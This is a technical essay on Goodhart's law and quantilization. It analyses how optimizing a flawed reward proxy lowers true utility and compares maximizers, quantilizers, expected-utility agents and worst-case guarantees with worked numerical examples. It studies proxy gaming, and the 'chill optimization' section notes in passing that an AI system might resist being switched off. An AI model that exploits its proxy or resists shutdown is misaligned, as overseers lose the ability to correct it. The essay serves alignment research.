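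All the errors in this example are the same size, so a slice of 0.1 per cent would contain only actions with V = 9. Under the conditions of the heavy-tailed theorem, this recovery never happens, because there are always larger errors further out that determine which actions rank highest.

A quantilizer with a moderate q can therefore have a much higher expected V than a maximizer or a quantilizer with a tiny q. But the *AISC team report* (2023), from AI Safety Camp, implies that choosing one particular action would do better still. In one of its simulations, each action's error is normally distributed, but its standard deviation is drawn at random, so some scores are much less reliable than others. Expected V rises with U up to a moderate score and then declines towards the overall average. An agent that knew this curve would choose an action at its peak instead of sampling from everything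 above a threshold.

It is an open question how common heavy-tailed errors are. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two reward models gave to thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. They take this as a strong indication that the errors are light-tailed too, though they measured only U, not the errors. They warn that later reward models may differ, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

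### Errors that depend on V

The assumption of independence may matter more than the tails. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* calls the assumption implausible because a proxy typically fails by behaving differently in different domains. Kwa and colleagues also think it is false in practice. They suggest that dependence explains why other researchers have seen the true score fall during optimization even though the reward models they examined appear to have light tails.

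If the errors in U are independent of V, selecting for high U never lowers expected V below the base distribution's average. Errors that depend on V can lower it, even if they average zero at each value of V. Suppose 99 per cent of actions have U = V = 1. The other 1 per cent have V = −20, and U is 100 too high for half of them and 100 too low for the other half. The errors average zero at both values of V, but the actions with the highest U, which is 80, all have V = −20.

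The maximizer therefore gets −20. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a bad action with probability 0.05, so its expected V is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−20) = −0.05. This is far better than the maximizer's result but worse than the 0.79 expected from sampling the base distribution, which ignores U.

### What the proxy leaves out

These models treat the error as noise and don't explain where it comes from. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) derive the error from designers' inability to list everything they care about. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and more of any attribute is better, but limited resources mean that they can't all be increased indefinitely. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

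They prove that if an agent maximizing such a proxy settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one of them were higher, the agent could reduce it, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and raise U. The agent reduces the omitted attributes only because they use up resources and contribute nothing to its score.

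This isn't always harmful. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is V = x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is U = x. The table gives some of the states that use up all the resources.

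| Happiness x (= U) | Beauty y | V |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Maximizing U leads to the last row. If the world starts at (3, 3), V falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), V rises from 4 to 4.25, and people are slightly better off even though all the beauty is gone.

The loss in V is concentrated near the maximum of U. Raising U from 4 to 4.25 lowers V by 1.75, so an agent that stopped a little short would avoid most of the loss. If a quantilizer's base distribution is uniform over the feasible states, the top 2 per cent by U are roughly those with x of at least 4. Their average V is about 4.8, compared with the maximizer's 4.25. The state (4, 2) has a V of 6, but only someone who knows that beauty matters would choose it over the others with the same x. The quantilizer's advantage also depends on its base distribution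 containing states with high x and some beauty. If every state in its top 2 per cent had y = 0, it would get less V than the maximizer as well as less U.

### When leaving something out is harmful

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which maximizing an incomplete proxy becomes arbitrarily harmful. For every level of V, the set of states that reach that level and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the lower limits on attributes, must be compact, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. They prove that this condition holds if and only if maximizing any proxy of this kind pushes V below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

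Neth argues that this condition, which he calls Compactness, is too weak because omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet maximizing U from (2, 2) is an improvement. He argues that the condition is also too strong, because it rules out any true utility function with a lowest possible value. If we squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an increasing S-shaped function, Compactness fails, but the maximizer still ends up in the same corner and misses the best state.

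He proposes two replacements. **Minimal Balance** requires that every state with the highest V has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximizing the proxy never reaches the best state. **Actual Balance** requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for any starting state, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2).

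Actual Balance is a more useful condition than Compactness because people can argue directly about whether the world today contains things that the proxy ignores and that they couldn't do without. It also requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, not a numerical scale. But it compares the maximizer with the status quo, not with a quantilizer. To find out whether a quantilizer does better, we still need the shortfalls of the actions it samples.

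A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not account for pure efficiency gains, such as sleeping in a bed instead of on the floor. The model allows every attribute to rise while some resources are unused, as at (2, 2), but each increase brings the limit closer. An agent that mostly found better ways of using resources would do less harm than the model predicts.

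Other theorems show only that a bad proxy or a bad comparison exists. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows for some catastrophic proxy. According to the paper, the proxy constructed in the proof is not particularly natural, and many proxies are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true utility, and proves that when an agent may choose any stochastic policy, every proxy is hackable except in trivial cases.

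A hackable proxy can still have the same best action as the true utility. Suppose V(ai) = i² for the ten actions, so that U and V rank the actions in the same order. A lottery that takes a10 with probability 0.49 and a8 with probability 0.51 has an expected U of 8.98 and an expected V of 81.64. Always taking a9 gives a U of 9 and a V of 81. V is hackable because the lottery is better by V but worse by U, yet a10 is the best choice by both.

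### Remedies for a failing proxy

If the harm comes from maximizing a fixed proxy for too long, designers could change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if, at each stage, the proxy counts the attributes whose increase would currently add the most and the least V per unit of resources, and the agent holds all the others constant. Under some further assumptions, the process converges to the best possible state. Neth objects that designers who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy.

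Neth prefers "chill optimization", in which people let the agent maximize the best proxy they have and stop it when things start getting worse. They need to know only whether V is rising or falling. That can be hard to tell, because harm may be delayed or have some other cause. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Neth doesn't think that obeying the axioms of decision theory would solve the problem either, because coherence doesn't make an agent's aims good. A quantilizer doesn't require anyone to watch V, but its designers have to choose q in advance.

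### Maximizing expected V instead

If designers can assign probabilities to what V might be, they can build an agent that maximizes expected V instead of U. In the example with the hidden flaw, this agent takes a9 and gets 9, while the quantilizer gets 8. The *AISC team report* explains that the agent also avoids the optimizer's curse, because its estimate of each action already allows for the chance that U is too high. If its probabilities are right, the action it chooses is on average as good as it expected.

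Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It is 50.1 per cent confident that its true utility is the number of turns it spends on the left, and 49.9 per cent confident that it is the number spent on the right. The robot goes left and stays there, as if the other possibility didn't matter. Armstrong argues that this is the best policy, although it can look strange, and that even someone who favours the right square would have agreed to it before learning which possibility would get the higher probability. Alternating between the squares would only waste turns in transit.

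He thinks people find such behaviour alarming because their real values differ from the robot's. People value variety, so they would not give up all fun for twice as much friendship. If each extra turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, and the robot also discounts later turns, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares. The agent therefore needs to account for diminishing returns. It also needs to include the true utility among its candidate utilities, without giving it an unfairly low probability, and to put all the candidates on comparable scales.

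Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that a real agent could meet such requirements. He accepts that maximizing expected V is best if the probabilities are objectively right or precisely express what the designers believe. But an agent is a small part of a much more complicated world, and its probabilities will at best be good enough. An average of several slightly wrong utility functions is then also slightly wrong, and Demski sees no reason it should withstand extreme optimization when the others don't.

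Giving the true utility a reasonable share of the probability does not help much either. Suppose the agent gives it 0.4 and gives a mistaken alternative 0.6. One plan scores −10 by the true utility and 10 by the alternative, and another scores 1 by both. The agent prefers the disastrous plan because its expected score is 2, compared with 1 for the other. Demski estimates that the true utility is guaranteed any consideration only if its probability is above one half.

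Armstrong replied in the comments that this is right only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential subtracts 100 from the score instead of 10, the disastrous plan's expected score drops to −34 and the agent rejects it. He also proposed defining the true utility by a process that constructs it from evidence about people, which would guarantee that it is among the possibilities. Demski agreed that such further assumptions are necessary but was less sure that this can be guaranteed, partly because people may not have an exact utility function.

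The quantilizer can again do better than an agent that maximizes expected V if the agent's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the agent believes that a10 has a 2 per cent chance of the flaw, when the real chance is 10 per cent. It calculates an expected V of 9.4 for a10 and 9 for a9, so it takes a10 and averages 7, while the quantilizer averages 8. An agent that maximizes its estimate of V has the same problem as one that maximizes U, because the estimate is now the proxy.

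Demski thinks any answer should account for the problems that quantilizing handles, though he doesn't claim that quantilizing is the answer. He likes how it links confidence to optimization, since designers who are surer of their utility function can safely optimize harder by using a smaller q. In the ten-action example, they should lower q from 0.3 to 0.1, where the quantilizer always takes a10, only if the chance of the flaw is below 5 per cent.

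## Dominance across a set of candidate utilities

Comparing choices by expected V requires a probability for each way the proxy might be wrong, and designers may have no basis for those probabilities. They may still be able to list the utility functions that could be the true one. They can then check whether some alternative Pareto-dominates the quantilizer, meaning that it does at least as well under every function on the list and better under at least one.

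If U is a candidate and has a unique top action, nothing Pareto-dominates the proxy maximizer. A dominating lottery would need an expected U of at least 10, and by the averaging proof, only the lottery that always takes a10 achieves that. A quantilizer with more than one action in its slice falls short of 10, so it cannot Pareto-dominate the maximizer. This remains true no matter how many candidates the designers add or how badly a10 scores under them.

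Both conditions are needed. If a9 also scored 10 by U, it would dominate a10 whenever at least one candidate preferred a9 and none preferred a10. The quantilizer can also dominate if the designers are sure that U is wrong and leave it off the list. For example, let B10 agree with U except that a10 is worth −20. If B10 is the only candidate, the maximizer gets −20 and the 0.3-quantilizer averages (8 + 9 − 20)/3 = −1, so the quantilizer dominates. But few designers could rule out that their proxy is right about these ten actions.

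Conversely, the maximizer Pareto-dominates the quantilizer if a10 scores at least as high as the slice's average under every candidate. This can happen even when the designers allow for flaws. Suppose they worry that a8, a9 and a10 share a flaw, and add to U a candidate under which all three are worth −20. The maximizer then scores 10 and −20 under the two candidates, while the quantilizer scores 9 and −20. The maximizer dominates because randomizing within the slice doesn't protect against a flaw that the whole slice shares.

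### Escaping the maximizer

One candidate utility that gives a10 a lower score than the slice's average is enough to prevent this. B10 does, so we can use U and B10 as the candidate set.

| Choice | U | B10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a10 | 10 | −20 |
| Always a9 | 9 | 9 |
| Always a8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 9 | −1 |
| a9 (0.9) or a10 (0.1) | 9.1 | 6.1 |

The maximizer no longer dominates the quantilizer, but a9 does, because it ties with the quantilizer under U and is 10 units better under B10. The lottery in the last row beats the quantilizer under both candidates, as does every other lottery over a9 and a10 that gives a10 a probability strictly between 0 and 10/29 (about 0.34).

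The quantilizer is dominated here because it sometimes draws a8, which is one unit worse than a9 under both candidate utilities. Moving the probability of a8 to a9 raises the quantilizer's scores to 9.33 and −0.67. The possibility that a10 is disastrous therefore rebuts only the claim that the maximizer dominates the quantilizer, and it also gives the designers a reason to choose a9.

The quantilizer is in a better position if the designers also suspect other actions. As with B10, let B9 agree with U except that a9 is worth −20, and let B8 agree with U except that a8 is worth −20.

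| Choice | U | B10 | B9 | B8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a10 | 10 | −20 | 10 | 10 |
| Always a9 | 9 | 9 | −20 | 9 |
| Always a8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −20 |
| Always a7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 9 | −1 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

No lottery over the ten actions Pareto-dominates the quantilizer now. A dominating lottery would be at least as good under every candidate and better under at least one, so it would have a higher weighted average utility for any positive weights on the candidates. But for some positive weights, no lottery scores higher than the quantilizer. If w10, w9 and w8 are the weights on B10, B9 and B8, and all the weights add up to 1, the weighted averages are 10 − 30w10 for a10, 9 − 29w9 for a9 and 8 − 28w8 for a8. Weights of about 0.083, 0.052 and 0.018, with the remaining 0.847 on U, make all three equal to 7.5, which is therefore the quantilizer's score. Every other action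 scores 7 or less, so no lottery can score above 7.5.

B8 isn't needed, because with weights of about 0.899 on U, 0.067 on B10 and 0.034 on B9, each action in the slice scores 8. To justify sometimes drawing a8, the designers need a candidate under which a9 is bad, but not one under which a8 is bad.

Many other choices are undominated too. Weights of about 0.795 on U, 0.1 on B10, 0.069 on B9 and 0.036 on B8 give a7, a8, a9 and a10 a score of 7 each. By the same argument, every lottery over those four actions is undominated, including always taking a10, always taking a7 and the 0.4-quantilizer. The 0.5-quantilizer is dominated, because it sometimes draws a6, and a7 is better than a6 under all four candidates. Pareto-dominance rules out some large values of q in this example, but it can't help the designers choose between 0.1 and 0.4.

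### Best on some weighting

With finitely many actions and finitely many candidates, a lottery is undominated exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of the candidates in which every weight is positive. Weights like those in the last example therefore exist for every undominated lottery. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved the equivalent result for games. A player's strategies correspond to the agent's actions, the opponents' possible moves to the candidates, and the player's beliefs about those moves to the weights. Cheng and Börgers extend the result well beyond games. Their theorem is about options on a finite list, but it covers a quantilizer if we add the quantilizer's lottery to the list as an eleventh option.

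The weights must all be positive. Suppose the candidates are U and the function W from the coherence argument, which assigns 1 to a8, a9 and a10 and 0 to everything else. The 0.3-quantilizer scores 9 under U and 1 under W, while a10 scores 10 and 1, so a10 dominates the quantilizer. If all the weight is on W, the quantilizer is still as good as any other choice, but any positive weight on U makes a10 better. Cheng and Börgers note that game theorists interpret a belief that gives every possibility some weight as a sign of caution.

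If zero weights are allowed, the theorem describes a weaker property, because a lottery then maximizes some weighting exactly when no alternative is strictly better under every candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* proves this version with an imaginary game. One player picks an action, an opponent picks a candidate, and the player receives the action's score under that candidate minus the score of the lottery being tested. Suppose that for every weighting some action beats the lottery. Then, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the player can guarantee a positive payoff by mixing actions, whichever candidate the opponent picks. That mixture is strictly better than the lottery under every candidate.

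When the candidates are U and B10 and the lottery is the 0.3-quantilizer, the payoff of a9 is 0 under U and 10 under B10, and the payoff of a10 is 1 under U and −19 under B10. The player's best mixture takes a9 with probability 2/3 and a10 with probability 1/3, which guarantees a payoff of 1/3. We reached the same lottery above by moving the probability of a8 to a9.

A geometric argument, which Cheng and Börgers call the classical approach, starts from an undominated lottery and finds weights for it. Each lottery corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected scores under the candidates. With ten actions, these points fill a solid shape with flat faces. An undominated lottery lies on the part of the surface that faces towards higher scores. A plane can touch the shape there without cutting into it, and the tilt of that plane gives the weights.

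The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist. They need not be probabilities or represent anyone's beliefs. Cheng and Börgers mention an application in which the candidates are the utilities of a society's members and each weight is how much a planner counts that person's utility.

### The weights must be flat across the slice

None of these works discusses quantilizers, but we can derive a condition for them as we did for dominance across states, by combining the theorem with the averaging proof. A weighted sum of candidates is itself a single utility function, so the averaging proof applies to it. A quantilizer is therefore undominated exactly when there are positive weights w1, w2 and so on, adding up to 1, and a number c such that

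Σ wj Vj(a) = c for every action a in the slice, and Σ wj Vj(a) ≤ c for every other action,

where the Vj are the candidates. Call such a weighting flat across the slice.

An agent with a flat weighting gains nothing by randomizing. In the example with four candidates, it expects 7.5 from each of a8, a9 and a10, and from any lottery over them. If its weighting is not flat in this sense, some individual action is strictly better than the quantilizer. So no weighting makes quantilizing better than every individual action.

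Avoiding Pareto-dominance never requires randomizing either. If a quantilizer is undominated, each action in its slice maximizes the same positively weighted sum of the candidate utilities, so always taking any one of those actions is undominated too. The designers could replace the 0.3-quantilizer with a9, or with a10, and still have an undominated choice.

The quantilizer's lottery is "redundant" in Cheng and Börgers' terms, meaning its expected utility equals that of a mixture of other options in every situation. They prove that a redundant option is never the only best choice. They also show that, under conditions that hold here, someone who must shorten a list of options before learning which situation they are in can keep only the options that are uniquely best in some situation and still always have a best choice available. In our example the shortened list is a7, a8, a9 and a10. An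 agent that will learn its weights later can therefore drop the quantilizer's lottery now without reducing the expected utility it can achieve.

Weights drawn at random would also almost never be flat. The possible sets of four weights that add up to 1 form a three-dimensional space, and requiring the three actions in the slice to tie imposes two equations, so the flat weightings form only a line segment within that space.

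Giving the three flaws equal weight doesn't produce a flat weighting, under which a10, a9 and a8 would tie. If B10, B9 and B8 all have weight w, then a10 scores 10 − 30w and a9 scores 9 − 29w, so a10 is ahead by 1 − w. When w rises past 0.1, the best choice changes from a10 to a7, and a9 and a8 are never best. For the three to tie, the designers must give more weight to a flaw the higher the flawed action ranks, as the weights 0.083, 0.052 and 0.018 do. The weighted shortfalls of a10, a9 and a8 are then 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Each extra unit of U comes with one extra unit of shortfall, so the two sides of the expected-shortfall test are equal and maximizing is as good as quantilizing.

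This does not show that quantilizing is unreasonable, because designers who assign no weights to the candidate utilities are not committed to weights under which a9 or a10 is better. But if they want a positive reason to randomize, they need something other than Pareto-dominance, such as a concern for the worst case over an infinite candidate set.

### Better on all candidates, best on some weighting

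The theorem compares the quantilizer with every lottery. If the comparison is only with single actions, "no alternative is better on all candidates" and "best on some weighting" come apart. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, illustrate this with three options and two states of the world. Option f pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, g pays 1 and 0, and h pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the second state is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. (Their example has one utility function and an unknown state, but the algebra is the same when candidate utilities take the place of states.)

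Three decision rules give three different answers:

- **Maximality**, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, rejects an option only if one alternative beats it for every probability in the range. It allows f, g and h.
- **E-admissibility**, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, requires an option to be best for at least one probability in the range. It allows f and g. Option h fails because one of the other two always has an expected payoff of at least 0.5.
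- **Γ-maximin** picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. It allows only h, with 0.4 against 0.25 for the others.

If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between f and g, doing so dominates h, just as the coin toss between A and B dominated C earlier. Maximality then rules out h as well.

The same thing can happen to a quantilizer when the possible flaws are mild. Let M10, M9 and M8 each agree with U except that the flawed action is worth 7 instead of −20.

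| Choice | U | M10 | M9 | M8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Always a9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 9 | 8 | 8.33 | 8.67 |
| a9 or a10, equally likely | 9.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The narrower 0.2-quantilizer, which takes a9 or a10 with equal probability, Pareto-dominates the 0.3-quantilizer. It ties under M10 and is better under the other three candidates. No single action dominates the 0.3-quantilizer, because always taking a10 is worse under M10, always taking a9 is worse under M9, and every other action has a lower U. The 0.3-quantilizer also fails the flatness condition. For a8, a9 and a10 to tie, M10 would need a weight of at least 2/3 and M9 at least 1/2, which is more than 1 in total.

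Someone who checks the quantilizer against the ten actions one at a time would wrongly conclude that it is undominated. An agent that can quantilize can randomize, so excluding lotteries from the comparison is hard to justify.

Allowing lotteries usually makes maximality and E-admissibility agree. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, cite Walley's theorem that the two criteria coincide if all mixtures are available and the set of probabilities is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. They also construct an exception with three acts and a set that lacks part of its boundary. One act is not best under any probability in the set, yet no mixture of the other two beats it under all of them. If one missing boundary point is added, the act is among the best choices at that point. This exception doesn't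 arise for the ten actions if the list of candidates is finite and we consider all positive weights.

### Incomplete preferences

So far, the candidate set has represented the designers' uncertainty about V. It can also represent the preferences of an agent that cannot or will not compare some options, such as the person who preferred neither the Fabergé egg nor the wedding album.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged in 1944 that people may not be able to compare every pair of options, and suggested that a theory without this assumption would use a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They left the details for others. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied them. They keep the usual requirements of transitivity and Independence, slightly strengthen the continuity axiom and drop Completeness. Given a mild restriction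 on the set of outcomes, which any finite set satisfies, they prove that preferences over lotteries meet these requirements if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in the set.

An agent whose preferences are given by U, B10, B9 and B8 therefore has no preference between a10 and the 0.3-quantilizer, and none between a10 and a8. This weakens the coherence argument against quantilizing. When U alone gave the agent's preferences, exchanging a10 for a8 was purely a loss. With all four functions, the exchange loses two units by U and gains 28 by B10, and the agent has no way to weigh the loss against the gain. It still prefers a7 to a6, so the argument still applies if the agent draws a6. The agent's incomplete preferences permit quantilizing but don't favor it over choosing a10.

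With U and B10 as the set, always taking a9 scores 9 under both functions, while the 0.3-quantilizer scores 9 under U and −1 under B10. Theories differ on whether the tie under U stops an agent from strictly preferring a9. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, compares the kind of agent that Dubra and colleagues describe with a coalition of people who follow the Pareto rule. Such a coalition prefers a9, because one member gains and nobody loses. In Evren's own theory, an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if every function in its set gives the first a strictly higher score. Each function describes a way the agent might actually choose. If guided by U, the agent would be indifferent between a9 and the quantilizer and might choose either, so overall it doesn't strictly prefer a9.

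The quantilizer is still dominated, because the lottery that takes a9 with probability 0.9 and a10 with probability 0.1 scores higher under both functions, so Evren's agent strictly prefers it. His stricter rule makes a difference in the example with U and W. There, a10 Pareto-dominates the quantilizer, but both score 1 under W. No lottery can score higher than that, so none is strictly better than the quantilizer under both functions.

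Evren's rule makes it easier to find every lottery an agent might choose, since maximizing any weighted sum of the utilities gives a permissible lottery, whereas under the Pareto rule a sum that gives some utilities zero weight can lead to a dominated one. If there are infinitely many outcomes, a lottery that is undominated under the Pareto rule may also maximize no function that respects all of the agent's strict preferences. Evren credits the game theorist Robert Aumann with showing that this can't happen when the available lotteries form a shape with finitely many flat faces, as the lotteries over ten actions do.

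### Which candidates to include

Whether a quantilizer is Pareto-dominated depends heavily on the candidate set, which the designers have to choose, but some of their choices make no difference. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets of functions represent the same preferences if one can be turned into the other by multiplying functions by positive numbers, adding constants to them and including weighted sums of functions already in the set. The designers therefore don't need to put the candidates on a common scale, as they would if they were maximizing expected V. If they multiply every score under B10 by 100, the flat weights change, but the same lotteries remain undominated.

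Averages of existing candidates are also unnecessary. For example, a function under which a10 is worth −5 and everything else is as in U is an equal mixture of U and B10. Any lottery that is at least as good as the quantilizer under both U and B10 is also at least as good under the mixture, so only the extreme candidates affect whether the quantilizer is dominated.

*A note against the maximality rule*, an online essay about imprecise probabilities, objects that the rule lets someone show that two options are both permissible just by finding, for each option, a plausible scenario in which it fails and the other doesn't, while ignoring how likely the scenarios are. The essay compares this to motivated reasoning. Someone who began with the whole range from 0.45 to 0.65 ends up using only its two endpoints and loses the information in between. The objection also applies to quantilizers. In the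 example with four candidates, B10 and B9 make the quantilizer undominated whether the designers consider those flaws a serious possibility or a remote one.

Some choices can still be dominated when the candidate set is wide. Suppose the designers are suspicious of all ten actions and include B1 to B10 along with U. Sampling from the base distribution has an expected score of 5.5 under U and 2.5 under B10. The 0.7-quantilizer, which takes each of a4 to a10 with probability 1/7, scores 7 under U and 2.71 under B10. It also scores higher under each of the other nine candidates, so it Pareto-dominates sampling from the base distribution, which ignores U. The 0.7-quantilizer is itself undominated, because some set of positive weights on the candidates gives a4 to a10 the same weighted average score, 3.9, and gives the other three actions less.

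Adding −U to the set would undo even this result. It is very easy to make actions tie by giving U and −U equal weights and the other candidates negligible but suitably chosen weights. If U and −U are the only candidates, equal weights give every action a score of zero, so every lottery over the ten actions is undominated, including always taking a1. Designers who want dominance to rule anything out must reject some utility functions as candidates.

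Changing a candidate's scores can change which options are undominated, even if the order of the options stays the same. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, study which transformations of the scores never remove a single option from the undominated set, whatever the options and scores. They find that, except in a degenerate case where every option ends up with the same score, such a transformation must apply a strictly increasing, concave function to each candidate's scores separately. A concave function flattens out as scores rise, so the transformation makes the agent more averse to risk.

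Options A, B and C from the earlier example score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) under the two candidates. If we replace every score by its square root, C scores 2 under both candidates, while the coin toss between A and B, which used to dominate C, averages about 1.58 under each. C now dominates the coin toss and is itself undominated, as Curello and colleagues' theorem allows. Their theorem applies only to single options, so a quantilizer, which is a lottery, can be undominated under one set of scores and become dominated when the designers adopt a more risk-averse version of the same candidates.

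## The worst-case guarantee that quantilizing gives

A worst-case comparison can give designers a reason to randomize, which Pareto-dominance does not. It ranks choices by the lowest expected V each could have. Decision theorists dispute whether it is rational in general to choose this way, but for designers who choose this way, a lottery can be strictly better than every action in it.

### Why the best lottery under a cost limit is a quantilizer

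Taylor's theorem starts with an unknown cost function, which assigns each action a number c(a) of zero or more for the harm that U leaves out. The designers don't know this function. They are willing to accept the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution D, or some fixed multiple of it. So they require that for every non-negative cost function

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a),

where P(a) is the probability that the agent's lottery takes action a.

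This requirement is equivalent to capping the probability P(a) of each action a at D(a)/q. It must hold for every cost function, including the one that assigns 1 to a10 and 0 to every other action. For that function, the expected cost is P(a10) under the lottery and D(a10) under the base distribution, so P(a10) can be at most D(a10)/q. The same argument works for every other action. Conversely, if P(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, multiplying each inequality by c(a) and adding them up gives the original requirement.

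The remaining step is to find the lottery with the highest expected U among those that respect the caps. Suppose q = 0.3, so that each of the ten actions can have a probability of at most 1/3. The lottery that takes a7, a9 and a10 with probability 1/3 each has an expected U of 8.67. Moving a7's probability to a8, which is below its cap, raises expected U to 9. Such a move is possible whenever a lottery gives some probability to an action while a higher-ranked one is below its cap. The best lottery therefore fills the caps from the top of the ranking downwards until the probabilities add up to 1. The actions it fills have a total base probability of q, so it is the q-quantilizer.

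According to MIRI's summary, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The multiple can reach this limit if all the cost falls within the top slice. If only a10 is costly, the 0.3-quantilizer takes it with probability 1/3 and the base distribution with probability 1/10, so the ratio is 1/0.3, the maximum. If only a1 is costly, the quantilizer's expected cost is zero.

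### From cost to true utility

To get a guarantee on V, we treat the shortfall, U minus V, as the unknown cost. We assume that it is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most C, the shortfall budget. The designers know nothing else about V, so their candidate set is now infinite and contains every V that fits these assumptions.

Let R be the largest ratio P(a)/D(a) for any action. A lottery's expected shortfall is at most R times the base distribution's, so it is at most C × R. An adversary who knows the lottery, but not which action it will draw, can reach this limit by putting the whole budget on the action with the largest ratio. The lowest expected V that a lottery can have is therefore

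guarantee = expected U − C × R.

If the lottery can take an action that has zero probability under D, there is no guarantee, because a shortfall on that action doesn't count against the budget.

Suppose C = 0.45 in the ten-action example. Each action has a base probability of 0.1, so the budget allows a total shortfall of 4.5, either on one action or spread over several.

| Top actions sampled | Expected U | Largest ratio R | C × R | Guarantee |
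|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.33 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 1.125 | 7.375 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 5.05 |

Widening the slice raises the guarantee as long as the next action's U is above the current guarantee. Adding a8 to the top two raises the guarantee from 7.25 to 7.5 because a8's U is 8, but then adding a7 lowers it because a7's U is only 7.

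Always taking a9 guarantees only 4.5, which is worse than always taking a10. In the earlier example with the hidden flaw, a9 was the best choice, but there the designers knew which action was suspect. Here the adversary can put the whole budget on whichever action the agent chooses. Carey makes the same point about agents that trade U off against how unusual an action is, since they still choose the single action with the best total. All ten actions in the example are equally common under D, so a penalty for unusual actions wouldn't change such an agent's choice of a10.

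### Why nothing guarantees more than 7.5

Suppose the shortfalls are 2.5 on a10, 1.5 on a9, 0.5 on a8 and zero on the rest. Their average under the base distribution is (2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.45, exactly the budget. The top three actions now each have a V of 7.5, and every other action has a V of 7 or less. No lottery can have an expected V above 7.5 under this candidate, so none can guarantee more than 7.5. The 0.3-quantilizer is the only lottery that guarantees 7.5.

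These are the same numbers that made the weighting flat across the slice in the four-candidate example. Under this V, the quantilizer is no better than always taking a8, a9 or a10, as the averaging proof implies. Its advantage is that the adversary can't do more damage by choosing a different V.

The same method gives the best slice for any budget C. If lowering every proxy score above some level to that level uses exactly the whole budget, that level is the best possible guarantee, and the best slice consists of the actions that score above it. For the ten actions, always taking a10 guarantees the most if C is below 0.1. The top two actions are the best slice if C is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the top three if it is between 0.3 and 0.6. Once C reaches 4.5, no strategy guarantees more than sampling from the base distribution, which ignores U. If the agent can also do nothing, and doing nothing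 is known to have a V of zero, it should act only when the best guarantee is positive. With a budget of 6 it should do nothing, because the best guarantee is then −0.5.

Carey concludes that in this setting maximizing is almost never best if C is above zero. This applies to continuous sets of actions, where each action has a base probability of zero and its shortfall can be unlimited. With ten actions, the maximizer has the best guarantee if the budget is small enough.

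### A better guarantee is not dominance

The guarantee describes only the worst case. If U matches the true utility everywhere, the shortfall is zero, the proxy maximizer gets 10 and the 0.3-quantilizer gets 9. The table compares the two for several ways of allocating a budget of 0.45.

| Shortfalls | V of always taking a10 | Expected V of the 0.3-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| 4.5 on a1 | 10 | 9 |
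| 4.5 on a9 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 on a10, 1.5 on a9, 0.5 on a8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4.5 on a10 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The quantilizer does better than the maximizer only in the last row, where U badly overrates a10. Someone who thinks such an error is unlikely can accept the proof and still prefer to maximize.

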